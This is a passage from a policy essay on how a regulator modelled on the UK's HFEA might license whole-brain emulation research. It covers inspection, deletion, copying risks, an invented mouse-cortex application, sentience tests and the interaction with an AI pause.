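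*The Interests of Digital Minds* suggests adapting the "three Rs" of animal research: replace animals where possible, reduce the number used, and refine methods to cause less pain. Replacement is complicated here because many people hope that emulated animals will replace living ones. The swap is a clear gain if an emulated mouse feels nothing, but if it can suffer as much as a living mouse, replacing 100 mice with 100 runs does not improve welfare, and the team may be tempted to do 10,000 because copies are so easy to make. Reviewers who followed Sandberg would count each run as one animal.

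Refinement may be easier in software. Birch points out that researchers would have much finer control over what they did to an emulation. They might, for example, block pain signals completely without a drug's side effects.

The HFEA's reviewers have no experience judging whether a project could help AI developers evade a pause. An emulation regulator would need separate reviewers for this, and they would often disagree with the other reviewers about publication. Birch wants signs of sentience published at once, but a full account of how the model produced them might include a learning rule useful to AI developers. Animal research offers a partial solution, because its review panels see confidential plans and have a duty not to disclose them. A regulator could publish what happened to the emulation and keep the method secret, though this would make it harder for outside scientists to check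 the regulator's judgement.

### Inspecting a data centre

An inspector visiting a data centre would learn little about what was running by looking at the machines, so most of the evidence would be in the records, as it is with embryos. A dishonest team could falsify a computer log as easily as a handwritten one, but a regulator could require the machines to send reports automatically, every minute, to a computer that the team did not control, which would be a better check than any the HFEA has for embryos.

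Inspectors could also repeat part of the experiment, which nobody can do with an embryo. If the team had saved the emulation's starting state, its inputs and any random numbers the model used, an inspector could run it again and check whether the results matched the log. But this would put the emulation through the same experience again, so it would be kinder to repeat a randomly chosen minute than a whole painful hour.

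### What to do at the end

British scientists must destroy an embryo when the experiment is over. The equivalent for an emulation would be deletion, but an inspector who watched a technician delete the file would not know whether another copy existed.

Deleting an emulation may also be wrong. Deleting an emulated fly or mouse seems no worse than killing a laboratory animal painlessly, which animal research often involves, but deleting a human emulation might amount to killing a person. BioEdge asks whether an emulated being is really dead if identical copies survive, and whether it would be disrespectful to keep deleting copies.

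The alternative is to pause the emulation and store it. This causes no suffering, but a thief or a less scrupulous government could restart the stored file decades later. Encryption would help if the laboratory and the regulator each held half the key. Nobody should license the first human emulation without deciding what will happen to it afterwards, and regulators cannot simply copy the requirement in embryo law to destroy embryos within 14 days.

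### A file that can be copied and restarted

A living embryo exists in one place and dies if neglected. Anyone who wanted to keep one past the legal limit would have to feed it, maintain the incubator and hide both from colleagues every day. If they stopped caring for it, the embryo would soon die and the offence would end. A saved emulation needs no care, so someone can leave it on a drive for ten years and then resume it from the same moment.

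Emulations can be copied, which weakens most of the HFEA's methods. Inspectors can detect a missing embryo by checking a laboratory's totals, but they could account for every registered copy of an emulation and still miss an unregistered one. Suspending a licence would also be less effective, because an emulation team could already have sent its model abroad, whereas embryos stay in the freezer.

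How easily a team could transfer its data depends on what it sends. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the images of a whole mouse brain would take about 250 years to transfer, while the finished model, at one or two terabytes, would take two to five hours. A regulator therefore has very little time to control the model, even though it has a long time to control the scan.

Security matters more for emulation research than for embryo research. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favoured open research on emulation. They concluded that openness would probably make emulation safer if people could keep the computers secure, but might make it more dangerous if they could not. An AI pause weakens the case for openness, because published methods could help people evade the pause even if nobody broke into a computer.

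Theft is the smallest problem for human emulations, because a thief would struggle to run a copy outside a monitored data centre. The HFEA's methods would therefore work best for human emulations, which matter most, at least until computers become much more efficient.

### An invented application

The following application is invented, and nobody has yet scanned a whole mouse cortex. An English university team has recorded some of the activity in a living mouse's neocortex, then scanned the whole neocortex. The team wants to run an emulation of the neocortex once, for an hour, at normal speed. Software would supply signals like those from the mouse's eyes and whiskers. The team would trigger an epileptic seizure in the emulation and test whether weakening one type of connection stopped the seizure from spreading. The emulation would not learn. Afterwards the team would delete the running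 copy and keep the scan.

The table puts this project through the HFEA's main questions, followed by two that embryo research does not raise.

| Question | This project | Could a committee answer it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a single project with a clear end? | One run of one hour | Yes |
| Is the person responsible suitable? | A neuroscientist with experience of running an animal laboratory | Yes |
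| Are the premises suitable? | A locked data centre that records who enters | Yes |
| Does it serve a permitted purpose? | Understanding epilepsy | Only by borrowing a purpose from embryo law |
| Does it need this emulation? | Flies have no cortex, and nobody can record every neuron in a living mouse | Partly |
| Does it need this many? | One copy | Yes |
| Did the donors consent? | The donor was a mouse | Does not apply |
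| Will it stop before the legal limit? | It stops after an hour | No, because there is no limit |
| Will the team destroy the material? | It promises to delete the running copy | Not with certainty |
| Could the emulation suffer? | Unknown | No |
| Could the results help someone evade an AI pause? | The model cannot learn, but it shows how a cortex is wired | Only roughly |

Reviewers would probably concentrate on accuracy, because if the model did not behave like a real cortex, the team would learn nothing about epilepsy and the run would have been unnecessary. The HFEA set feasibility aside when it renewed Kathy Niakan's licence, but an emulation committee could not do that here. It could borrow Niakan's plan of working in steps. The team would first run a cubic millimetre of cortex, and would run the whole cortex only if the small patch matched recordings from living mice.

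The question about suffering is harder. Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, recommends asking whether something is a sentience candidate instead of whether it is sentient. That question is easier, but his tests do not settle it for an emulated cortex without a body. He would judge a whole emulated mouse by its behaviour, and such a cortex has none. For neural organoids he proposes a different rule, under which an organoid becomes a candidate if it has a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that produces cycles of sleep and waking.

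The invented cortex has no brainstem, so it seems to fall outside the rule. But in a living mouse, signals from the brainstem keep the cortex awake. To make the emulation behave like a waking cortex, the team might have to write software that imitates those signals, which could count as an artificial equivalent and make the emulation a sentience candidate. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers also disagree about how much of the body a faithful emulation needs. Some think a simple simulated body would be enough, while others think the emulation might need hormones and other details of the original body.

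Metzinger thinks suffering requires consciousness and a model of oneself, among other things. Without a self-model, he argues, a system could not experience pain as its own. An emulated cortex with no body might lack one, but no committee could confirm this by inspecting the software.

A cautious committee could allow the run without the waking signals, which might be like doing the experiment under anaesthetic. If that version proved too unrealistic to be useful, the team would have to apply again. This is a sensible compromise, but the committee would be inventing policy as it went along. The HFEA's Licence Committee did not have to decide whether Niakan's embryos could suffer, because Parliament had already ruled out embryos old enough for the question to arise. An emulation committee would need Parliament to set a similar limit. Even a ban on scanning whole mammal brains would not cover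 this case, because the team scanned only the cortex.

### Larger rewards for cheating

Embryo research has seldom made anyone rich, but a human emulation could be worth a great deal because its owner could copy a skilled worker thousands of times. Metzinger worries that suffering might become profitable if an AI system that could not escape its pain learned faster than one that felt nothing. He notes a warning that a better understanding of suffering could help malicious people cause it, and mentions military uses as a risk.

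The HFEA's best protection is that scientists want to publish. This protection would be weaker for emulation, because a company or an army could use a secret emulation without publishing anything. An emulation regulator would therefore need stronger powers than the HFEA has, including the power to impose large fines on companies and to protect employees who report their employers.

Birch sees little obvious commercial value in emulating animal nervous systems, and human emulations probably won't be sold for decades. That is a good reason to create the regulator early, before any company has a product to defend. But an AI pause could make research on the brain profitable sooner by making its findings more valuable.

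### Agreement between states

Britain could regulate embryo research on its own because experiments in other countries did not undermine its rules. A British ban on painful experiments with emulated mice would likewise protect mice emulated in Britain, though not those emulated elsewhere. But a national ban would not suppress methods that help people build forbidden AI, because another country could publish them.

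The record of international control is discouraging. Chesterman describes two failed campaigns for control by an international body, one for air power and one for atomic energy, though more modest oversight of civil aviation and nuclear power followed. Verity Harding prefers the example of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed despite the Cold War.

The need for international agreement is a weaker objection to licensing emulation during an AI pause, because a working pause would already require the main AI powers to inspect each other's chips. They could add emulation to those inspections. If states could not agree on a pause, an emulation licence would do little to stop AI developers, and a national regulator could concentrate on suffering.

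### Too few independent experts

So few people work on emulation that a reviewer would often be a rival or former colleague of the applicant. The HFEA handles a similar problem with lay members and declarations of interest. An emulation regulator with as many projects as the HFEA has research licences would need only about 12 reviews a year, if each project needed two reviewers every three years. Neuroscientists from neighbouring fields could do many of these reviews.

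Recruiting more neuroscientists would not help a licensing body decide whether an emulation can feel, because they have no agreed test, and Birch doubts that anyone will ever have a decisive one. He would let experts identify the sentience candidates and then ask a panel of ordinary citizens what precautions were proportionate. The panel would consider whether a precaution was acceptable in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than necessary, and consistent with how society treats similar risks. It would resemble the HFEA's lay majority, with the advantage that citizens would settle general policy before any applicant was waiting for an answer.

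### One regulator or several

Chomanski opposes a single central authority because he thinks emulations would be vulnerable and competing institutions would protect them better. A lone regulator could become too close to the laboratories it licensed, leaving emulations with nobody else to turn to.

Competition between licensing bodies could let a team apply to the most lenient one. It would be safer to require several bodies to approve the same project, with any of them able to stop it. An animal welfare panel could judge suffering while a security panel judged the danger to the pause. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics found that no single authority could deal with every problem raised by neural organoids, and emulation seems likely to span at least as many areas of regulation. Requiring several approvals would slow projects down. Niakan dealt with two committees that each wanted the other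 to go first, which suggests that the law should fix the order.

### Whether a licence makes the work respectable

The Lozier Institute, an American anti-abortion group, argues that the 14-day rule diverted attention from "a 0-day rule", under which scientists would not experiment on embryos at all. Someone who thinks it wrong to create minds for experiments could similarly object that once a respected public body had licensed emulation research, people might stop asking whether anyone should do it.

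Defenders of the HFEA can reply that embryo research was legal in Britain before 1990, so licensing added restrictions to existing work. Emulation research is also legal today, since the software generally needs no special licence, so a regulator would make the work harder to do, even if it also made it look more respectable.

An AI pause could reverse this. If a government banned most advanced AI research but exempted licensed emulation, the licence would make the work possible. Money and talented people from the closed AI laboratories might move into the one field still open. Lay members and a rule that a tied vote means refusal would provide some protection, but the regulator's existence would still depend on the research continuing. To keep the public asking whether the work should happen at all, legislators could give the exemption an expiry date, so that emulation research would have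 to stop unless they voted to renew it.
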